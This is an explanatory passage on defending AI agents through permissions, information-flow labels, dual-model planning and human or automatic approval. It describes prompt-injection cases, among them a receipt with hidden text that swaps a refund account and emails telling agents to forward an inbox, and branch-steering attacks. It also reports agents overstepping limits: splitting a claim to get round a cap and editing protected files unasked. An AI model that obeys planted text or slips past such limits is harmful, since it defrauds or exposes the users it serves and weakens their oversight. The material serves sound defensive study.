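Network limits restrict where an agent can act, and permissions restrict what it may do there. Permissions take effect at an *enforcement point*, the place where software checks an action against a rule before the action happens. An instruction to the model is not an enforcement point, because the model may not follow it.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for this check, from the harness to the service that carries out the request. A check in the harness can take account of the user's task, but the agent may have another route to the tool. A check at the service is much harder to avoid, but the service usually receives only a login, which doesn't show what task the request is for. They recommend combining checks at several of these places.

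Suppose Priya asks her company's expense assistant to "sort out my expenses for the Leeds trip". The assistant can search her mailbox for receipts, submit claims and start *sub-agents*, which are other agents that each do part of the task.

### Five levels of permission

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels. For Priya's request, the limits might look like this:

| Level | What it limits | Expense assistant |
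|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model has | Receipt search and claims, but not payroll |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | No claims until the assistant has collected the receipts |
| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | Claims only in Priya's name |
| Data | How much of a result goes back to the model | The shop, date and amount, but not the rest of the email |
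| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that reads photographs of receipts can't submit claims |

A developer who sets only the first level leaves each remaining tool unrestricted. An assistant with no payroll tool could still submit a claim in somebody else's name. The data level also gives some protection against prompt injection, since a shop name, a date and an amount leave little room for planted instructions.

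### Access tokens

The simplest way to let the assistant into Priya's accounts would be to give it her password. It could then do anything she can, and the company's records would show its actions as hers. She would have to change the password to shut it out. An API key, a long secret that a program sends with each request, has a similar weakness. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and the service can't distinguish an agent doing its job from one following a stranger's instructions.

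An *access token* is a credential that gives access to only part of an account, usually for a limited time. OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access an account. When a user connects an AI assistant to a mail service through OAuth, she logs in to the service herself, and the service gives the assistant a token with a *scope*, such as reading mail, and an expiry time. The assistant never receives her password, and the service can cancel the token without locking her out.

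Surapani and colleagues say scopes are still too coarse for agents. A scope called "email.send" permits sending mail but doesn't restrict the recipient, the content or the task. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds the details of a particular transaction. Another design, the *macaroon*, is a token that lets its holder add conditions. The expense assistant could give a sub-agent a copy that works for ten minutes and opens only one folder.

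Expiry times also fit tasks badly. A one-hour token stays valid for 55 minutes after a five-minute job ends, but expires halfway through a two-hour job. With *just-in-time* access, the system issues a token only when the agent proposes a particular action and the action passes a check. The agent needs a credential to request the token, so it gets a basic identity that proves which program is running but doesn't authorise any action. The Frontier Model Forum reports that users can already grant some agents one-time access to sensitive information. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials.

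### A policy for an expense assistant

A token can't express every limit, so the company also needs a policy. For Priya's trip, it might read:

1. Allow searches of Priya's mailbox for receipts dated 3–5 November.
2. Allow a claim in Priya's name for up to £150 if it includes one of those receipts.
3. Refuse any claim that pays into an account other than the one on Priya's payroll record.
4. Ask Priya's manager about a claim in her name for more than £150 that includes one of those receipts.
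5. Refuse everything else.

Rule 3 overrides rules 2 and 4.

The assistant first claims £42.60 for a train ticket, attaches the receipt and gives Priya's usual account. Rule 2 covers this and rule 3 doesn't apply, so the claim goes through.

Next, the assistant reads a restaurant receipt with hidden text that gives a new account for refunds. The assistant claims £95 and enters that account number. The claim satisfies rule 2, but the software rejects it under rule 3, whatever the model has concluded about the account. The software returns the reason, so the assistant can correct the number and try again.

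The third claim, a £310 hotel bill, exceeds the limit in rule 2, so it goes to the manager under rule 4. If the manager agrees, the software should permit that one claim and leave the £150 limit in place, so that the approval doesn't loosen the rules for later claims.

Like the Duke filter for laboratory scripts, these checks involve no language model. But the assistant could get round the limit by splitting the hotel bill into claims of £110, £100 and £100 and attaching the same receipt to each, because rule 2 would allow all three. A persistent agent might do this even without an attacker. To prevent it, the software has to take earlier claims into account.

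### Checking each call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that applies rules of this kind to every tool call. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can propose changes as results come in. A separate program then uses logic to determine whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If it wouldn't, the new policy takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval.

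In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that is in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding those tools, which needs approval. Its next change restricts Slack messages to the user's own account and takes effect at once. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if this instruction deceives the model that writes the policy, permission to send email would expand the policy, and the approver can refuse it.

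Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second test, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and many of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. In these tests the software approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates reflect how well the model wrote policies, and the logical check did not help block attacks. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%, and review by a security-conscious person cut it to zero.

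Those agents ran on GPT-4o, which is much easier to deceive than current models. Progent's rules also helped a more resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, which followed 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks without them and 0.5% with them.

Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. If a user wants to book a hotel, a misleading page can steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, and the policy has to allow either. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks of this kind from AgentDojo. Progent also doesn't cover agents that control a screen.

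*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules made up of an event, a condition and a response. Under one rule, when an agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. This could catch a mistake if the user tells the agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning their son, and the agent picks a new colleague with the same name. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

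With AgentSpec's hand-written rules, a household robot agent completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories. Without them, it completed 78.57% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. For a programming agent, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run in response to risky instructions. Most of the programs they didn't flag came from two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the test asked for. Wang and colleagues developed the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results are weak evidence of how well the rules work against hazards nobody has described.

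The checks add very little time. AgentSpec took about 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions, while the agents' runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. Progent's rule checks are probably quick too, but after a tool call it may also call a language model twice, first to decide whether the policy needs to change and then to write the change. These calls presumably take much longer than the check.

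### Remembering earlier steps

A rule that considers one call at a time gives the same answer whenever the call is the same. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example in which this can't be right. An agent may read a company's confidential inventory and may upload a harmless status report to an outside site:

1. The agent uploads the report.
2. It copies the inventory over the report. Nothing leaves the computer.
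3. It runs exactly the same upload command as in step 1, which would now send out the inventory.

A rule based only on the command must allow both uploads or block both. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues published in November 2026, marks the inventory as sensitive, and the mark passes to the report in step 2. The policy lets the agent upload only public files to that site, so Tether blocks step 3. It also blocks the upload if the agent first copies the inventory through several other files.

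The other two systems could miss this case. Progent's model would have to detect the copy and narrow the policy, but Progent treats writing a file as a step that generally needs no policy update. An AgentSpec condition can examine the whole run so far, but someone must anticipate the sequence and write code to detect it.

Tether also deals with a problem specific to agents that run commands: a short command can start a script that does almost anything. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, so that changes don't affect the real files, and records the command's requests to the operating system. A proxy holds back any outgoing network traffic. Tether translates the record into simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and applies the policy to them. If the policy allows every action, the changes and the traffic go through. Otherwise, Tether discards them.

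Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two tests of programming and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. They also ran Anthropic's auto mode, in which a language model reviews proposed actions, on the same attacks. Auto mode blocked 91.6% with its default rules and 89.2% with Tether's policy as its instructions. It missed attacks inside scripts, whose effects weren't apparent from the command.

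Tether doesn't track programs that keep running in the background or data inside databases, though a stricter policy can block both. No system of this kind can recognise malicious code that an agent writes into a file it is allowed to edit, and roughly a quarter of the runs outside Tether's scope depended on content in this way. Tether also doesn't yet keep counts or totals, which it would need to catch Priya's split hotel bill.

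Tether's policy comes with machine-checked proofs, including one that no permitted sequence of actions sends secret data to an outside host. The proofs assume that Tether has correctly translated commands into actions. When Sistla and colleagues used another agent to attack an early version, 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because of gaps in the tracing. After two rounds of repairs, none did. The attacks helped find translation errors that the proofs couldn't detect.

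### From a goal to exact limits

Priya never mentioned £150, 3–5 November or her payroll account. A colleague could probably guess most of what she meant, but an enforcement point needs exact limits on operations, objects, recipients, time and how far the agent may pass on its authority. Surapani and colleagues call these limits an *authorization envelope*. It is unclear from Priya's request whether the envelope should include dinner with a client or the extra night she spent with a friend.

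For some tasks, the right limits aren't known at the start. The agent with the to-do list, for example, needed Slack only after it had read the email. A genuine need for more authority and an attacker's request for it both arrive as text from outside, so the software can't tell them apart by source alone. A person or a system still has to write the rules.

An administrator can set limits that hold for every task, such as rule 3, but doesn't know what Priya wants today. Rules loose enough to allow everyone's work leave room for attacks, and detailed rules take a long time to develop. According to Sistla and colleagues, the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux. Tether's own policy has 24 rules and many exceptions.

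Priya knows what she wants but may not know what each tool can do. If her request is vague, the policy may be too loose, and she may approve an expansion of it that she should refuse. In Progent's test with human review, the reviewer never allowed payments without a restriction on the recipient, but an employee in a hurry may be less careful.

A language model can write rules quickly but may make them too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write rules for AgentSpec. Its rules for protecting important configuration files covered the files in its examples but missed similar ones. Its rules against harmful pouring banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, but one made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Newer models probably write better rules, but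 they still have to guess what a vague request leaves out.

Because administrators, users and models fail in different ways, it makes sense to combine their rules in a fixed order. Progent applies an organisation's rules first, and users and models cannot add rules that permit what those rules forbid. Tether helps administrators check the rules they write. An administrator states a requirement, such as that secret data must never enter the agent's context, and a language model searches for either a machine-checkable proof that the rules meet it or a sequence of actions that violates it. Checking rules this way is much easier than reading 24 of them and trying to imagine every combination.

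### Authority across several agents

A sub-agent can receive more authority than its part of the task needs. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid login and pays. This is a form of Hardy's confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to misuse its authority, but here the request passes through a second agent. To prevent this, each agent should pass on the original limits when it delegates, and should be able only to tighten them.

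Even agents with suitably narrow permissions can be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) therefore proposes limiting what an agent can bring about through other agents as well as what it may do itself. The theory links one agent to another if their permissions reach sufficiently distant parts of the organisation and either the second reads something the first writes or the two can communicate. An agent's *effective autonomy* includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence through a chain of links.

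The distance between two actions on different resources is

*d* = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D*+1)</sup>

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the resources' sensitivity. In Parisel's example company, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With *F* = 1.75, the distance between an action in Finance and one in Engineering is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. Finance and Legal share only the company itself, at depth 0, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875.

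A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions that are further apart than a set budget.
- The company has explicitly authorised every link.
- No group of agents can combine their authority in certain harmful ways, such as when one agent influences another that controls its access.

The example company breaks the last condition. One agent requests access to a restricted release, and a second decides on the request after reading evidence that the first has written. The first agent can therefore influence the decision on its own request, though someone reviewing each permission separately might find nothing wrong. Priya's assistant would be in the same position if it wrote the summaries that an approval agent used to decide on her claims.

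Parisel illustrates the theory with this company but doesn't test it on real agents. The method is deliberately cautious, counting everything a reachable agent may do, whether or not the first agent could cause it. In a company where all the agents share a chat channel, it might link most of them and produce too many warnings to be useful. The company can raise the threshold for a link, but may then miss harm that builds up through several small steps.

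### The cost of narrow permissions

In the tests so far, such narrow permissions interfered fairly little with agents' work. Agents completed about the same share of tasks with Progent as without it. AgentSpec's rules reduced the household robot's success on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, or about one in every 13 tasks it would otherwise have completed. Tether wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%.

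Some of Tether's refusals were reasonable. In 50 of the 74 runs, the agent edited a protected file without being asked to, often while installing software or testing permissions. In seven, it contacted an outside site that wasn't declared in the task. The other 17 are harder to defend. The agent ran a command that searches every file, including the secret ones, so Tether treated it as having read them and blocked its later actions.

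Coarse limits can be less useful and less secure than narrow ones. In the AgentDojo tests, one rival defence selected the tools for each task and removed the rest. It completed fewer tasks than Progent and let more attacks through, because it could only withhold a tool entirely or allow it for any purpose. Without a rule about accounts, Priya's company might have to withhold the claims tool altogether.

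The measured rates may still understate the problem of false alarms in everyday use. Sistla and colleagues refined Tether's policy on runs from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones, so it may block more than 4.7% of harmless runs on new tasks. Attacks are also much rarer outside a test. If 10 of 10,000 runs contained an attack and Tether's rates held, it would stop all 10, along with about 465 harmless runs. Even in a test made up of risky instructions, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the 333 programs AgentSpec flagged to be harmless.

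A bank might accept 465 needless refusals to prevent ten thefts, but somebody using an agent to tidy a folder might well turn the protection off. A needless refusal is also less disruptive if the agent can correct its request and carry on, as the expense assistant could, than if the run stops and the user has to start again.

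## Tracking where data came from

Tether can block a command that it allowed earlier, because it tracks what has since gone into the file. Software can track trust in a similar way. Priya's login lets her assistant email a colleague, which is fine when she asks for it but may be harmful when the instruction comes from a web page. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, point out that something can influence an agent's decision without justifying it, as when a false note in the agent's memory causes an action. To check what influenced an action, software has to follow data from where it enters the system to where the agent uses it.

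### Two labels and one rule

The method, *information-flow control*, dates from the 1970s. It attaches a provenance label to each piece of data, usually with one part for trust and one for secrecy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write T for trusted and U for untrusted, and L for public (low secrecy) and H for secret (high secrecy). When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lower trust and the higher secrecy:

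(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (*t*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) = (*t*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *t*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *s*<sub>2</sub>)

Here ⊔ means "combined with", T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H.

Suppose Priya asks her assistant to compare a hotel's group rates with her team's budget and email the result to her colleague Tom. The hotel's web page is labeled (U, L) because a stranger wrote it and anyone can read it. The budget file is labeled (T, H) because the finance department wrote it and only some staff may read it. The comparison draws on both, so its label is (U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H).

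The label H doesn't show whether Tom may read the comparison, so a more precise system stores a list of permitted readers. Only people who may read every input may read the result. Everyone may read the web page, but only Priya and Tom may read the budget, so only they may read the comparison. The assistant can send it to Tom but not to the hotel.

Costa and colleagues combine this secrecy check with a trust check, which blocks actions with real consequences if they depend on untrusted data. If one model has read everything, the trust check stops Priya's assistant from sending even an ordinary email to Tom. The web page was in the context when the model wrote the request, and the software can't tell which words in the context led the model to choose Tom, so it has to treat the whole request as untrusted.

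### The dual-model pattern

The way round this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

1. The controller passes the request to the planning model, which can call tools.
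2. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1 and gives the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The planner asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. Willison lets the planner see the quarantined model's answer only if the controller has confirmed that it is on a fixed list.

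In Priya's case, the planner would choose the email tool and Tom's address without reading the hotel's page. The request and recipient would be trusted and only the body of the email would be untrusted, so a sensible policy could allow the email to be sent.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and because a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. The solution can also fail when the planner needs an address from somebody's messages, since a hostile message can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The planner then sends the email to the attacker, even though the steps it planned were correct.

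### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds labels to deal with this gap. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example in which an agent has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3 pm:

1. The planner turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. The planner hasn't seen the channel's messages.
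2. An interpreter runs the program and labels the messages with their sources and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address, which inherits the messages' labels.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter applies a policy for that tool, which allows or refuses the call based on the labels.

Untrusted data can fill in the address but can't add a step to the program. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses this call, because anyone in the channel could have written the address. This stops an attacker, but also an honest request unless the user supplies Bob's address.

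CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so it may refuse a step after most of the plan has already run. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole program before it runs. It can check that a security agent always gets approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test provides little evidence about how well CaMeL enforces its own rules.

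### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, plans one step at a time and keeps a label for the conversation so far. When a tool returns a result, FIDES shows the planner any part that wouldn't make this label more restrictive and hides the rest in variables. The planner might therefore see an email's date but not its text.

This lets FIDES handle some tasks in which the next step depends on what an email says. Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar:

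1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their untrusted text.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request. The software accepts only yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The answer in step 2 is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction. FIDES can include the type of answer in its label, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer, but not free text, influence an action. An attacker can still change a no to a yes and so add a false meeting. Several such answers also carry more information together, since ten can distinguish 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, cases.

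Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Microsoft's documentation describes FIDES as experimental.

### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024), which Shi and colleagues used to test Progent, contains 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace chat accounts. It also has 629 security cases, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert the agent from the user's task. Automatic checks determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

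Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The task scores in this table are averages across the four kinds of account:

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, label checks | 50.0% | 0 |

Label checks stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent could complete. FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points of that loss, and its advantage grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

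The zeros depend partly on how the researchers set up and scored the test. They marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. They also discounted three attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful against FIDES with checks. They discounted attacks for reasons such as the policy permitting the action, or the attack changing only the wording of a text.

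*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests suggest that it reduces task performance more than this. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49. Another 22 plans ran but didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL's policies blocked most or all of the remaining 26. The researchers didn't report how many tasks Haiku completed without CaMeL, so some of the 22 failures may be unrelated to CaMeL.

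Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for teams in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each model, with CaMeL's fixed plans but no policies on labels. The table gives the share that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
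| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents succeeded because one agent copied text from a tool result into its written instructions to another, whose planner treated the text as a request from its user. The version for teams prevents this by passing such text in separate variables that the second planner can't read.

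On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance work, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending CaMeL across the whole team of agents lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point.

CaMeL therefore has clear drawbacks for the newest models and almost no benefit that AgentDojo can measure, because these models already resist AgentDojo's attacks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. That warning is reasonable, since Opus 5 did far worse against the stronger attacker in Anthropic's own tests. A planner that never reads the attacker's text offers more dependable protection, because making the text more persuasive doesn't affect it.

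### False values and unforeseen steps

A fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding steps, but the attacker can still supply false values for the existing ones. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with instructions that make the quarantined model write an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. A policy could require the summary itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of a stranger's email.

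The secrecy guarantee also has a gap. FIDES prevents an agent from copying secret data into a message for the wrong reader, but the agent's choices can still reveal information, as with the sugar-free catering order. Closing this gap completely would mean blocking almost every outside action after the agent had read anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest in systems where data and instructions are interchangeable, because such systems can leak information efficiently through their choice of steps.

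CaMeL's interpreter can also fail to track this kind of influence. For example, a program might set an approval to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a web page contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the approval stays at "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the page determined the outcome. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits this fault.

These designs work poorly for tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in this category, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks. If a user asks an agent to complete everything on today's to-do list, CaMeL's planner would have to write the program before the list was read. FIDES can let the quarantined model choose from a fixed menu, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, but the menu won't cover every item. Many of the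 banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks them as intended, because a genuine bill and a fraudulent one can look the same.

Most failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests also came from plans the agent couldn't change. In some, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued anyway. AgentDojo may understate this problem. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and plans that have to change along the way. AgentDyn also includes third-party instructions that help the agent do its job.

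### How labels spread

Under the combining rule, labels can only become more restrictive. Suppose an assistant reads three files. The first is open to Priya, Tom and Ana, the second to Priya, Ana and Lee, and the third to Priya, Tom and Lee. Only Priya may read all three, so the assistant can no longer email anyone else. It can't even send Tom a sentence from the first file, which he is allowed to read. Trust disappears faster, because one web page makes the whole context untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term *label explosion* for this process, in which every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels become useless. On AgentDojo, the ordinary agent fell from 84.3% to 41.9%, which shows how quickly this can happen.

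Hiding data in variables, as CaMeL and FIDES do, keeps the planner's own label from changing. Labelling each field separately also helps, since an email's date can stay trusted when its text is not. But the separate labels stop being useful once the fields enter a model's context, because the model processes everything in its context together.

Costa and colleagues describe another approach, a 2024 method that identifies which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from only those parts. The new answer needs only the labels of those parts. If Tom's sentence came from the first file, the labels on the other two would no longer restrict it.

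*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels, which would estimate how much information an output contains about each input. This could let a system send an email that contains very little information about a secret document. But the amount of information is a poor measure of harm, since a four-digit PIN contains only about 13 bits and leaking it can still do damage.

FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), lets labels spread and uses them to decide what to check. It lists every record that an outgoing message might draw on, then has a language model compare the message with those records. The model can catch a paraphrase that a search for exact words would miss, but an attacker may be able to fool it. A system could also relabel a document as trusted after a filter finds no planted instructions, but Costa and colleagues warn that this weakens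 the guarantee because the filter can be wrong.

### Screens, sound and live streams

An email has separate fields for its sender, date and text, but a screenshot of a bank's website may show the bank's buttons next to a third party's advertisement, and nothing in the image records who supplied each. The safest choice is to treat the whole screenshot as untrusted and have the AI system plan its actions without it.

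In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this by having the planner write a complete program before the system read the screen. Each program had to allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and windows that might already be open. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

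Those branches give an attacker more to target. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They call this *branch steering* because the attacker influences which existing step the agent takes, without adding a new one. Neither comparing the screenshot with the page's code nor asking a second model reliably stopped it.

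*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with a new set of 101 tasks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with the dual-model pattern, so separating the models gave very little protection here. The researchers' system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the run, such as which websites it may contact and which values it may send. It then checks outgoing web requests instead of clicks, because the same click can open a tab or confirm a payment. None of the 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded.

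COBRA also made agents less capable. Given five attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks without it and 38.8% with it. COBRA's limits are precise only if someone has approved a list of the operations each website offers. In another test, all 14 attacks that misused an operation on a permitted site succeeded without such a list, and none succeeded with it. COBRA can't reliably check a price that appears only on the screen, and it doesn't cover desktop programs that write directly to the disk.

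Sound poses a more basic problem, because these designs start from a trusted request, and a streaming model can't reliably tell whether a spoken request came from its owner. Software could try to recognise the owner's voice, but it would then label a convincing imitation as trusted. A typed request or a button press would be a safer starting point.

In a continuous stream, one second of untrusted sound or video would also restrict everything the model does afterwards, unless the system kept it away from the planner. This separation could work for a narrow request, such as telling the user when a pan boils. A quarantined model could answer yes or no every second, and the plan would need only one action. A request to help whenever something goes wrong is much harder, because the planner would have to anticipate each problem and the right response before seeing or hearing anything.

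## Approval by people and by automatic reviewers

Priya might tell a genuine bill from a fraudulent one at a glance, which FIDES can't do. A system can therefore ask for her approval before taking an action, provided she has the information and time to decide. Developers increasingly have a second AI model approve actions instead, mainly because people stop reading the approval requests.

### What a person needs to know

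Suppose Priya's manager receives a prompt about the £310 hotel claim that names only the action: "Allow submit_claim?" The manager can't meaningfully consent unless the prompt also shows the target (Priya's usual account), the effect (the company pays £310) and whether anyone can undo the action (the finance team can cancel until Friday).

Approval prompts in coding agents often give people too little information to judge an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts behind 31 of 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. Even an expert may be unable to judge a command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files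 in one project and the source code in another, because each project's own files determine what the command does.

An approval prompt can also show the wrong file. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported that several coding assistants asked for permission to edit a harmless file when the edit would change a sensitive one. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's model had identified the real file in its reasoning, but the developer saw only the harmless name. Anthropic considered this outside its threat model because the developer had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. The argument from approval is weak, since nobody can meaningfully approve a change to a file the prompt didn't show. Current versions of Claude Code display a warning. Another tool, Windsurf, wrote the file before its approval buttons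 appeared, so refusing only undid the change.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts make it clearer whether an action is reversible, and that users be able to refuse a whole approach as well as a single action, so that an agent doesn't then try a different command for the same purpose.

### Approval fatigue

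If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one, reviewing an hour of actions takes about 67 minutes, so even a reviewer who did nothing else would fall behind.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action took about 8 seconds over each; at that rate, 200 actions would take 26 minutes. They blocked only 59.6% of the unrequested actions. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason, since 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Some of the actions looked helpful. Of 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm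 a flight and 12 let it read private messages.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers in which the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

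The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than most developers. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automatic replacement for manual approval. The decline during sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful, since the figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for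 how much people used agents, which could have affected the comparison because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts.

Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without careful checking, perhaps because such a list gives them something concrete to check. All these answers are self-reported. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

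Too many approval prompts can lead users to turn them off, leaving the system's actions unreviewed. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### The dispute over trust prompts

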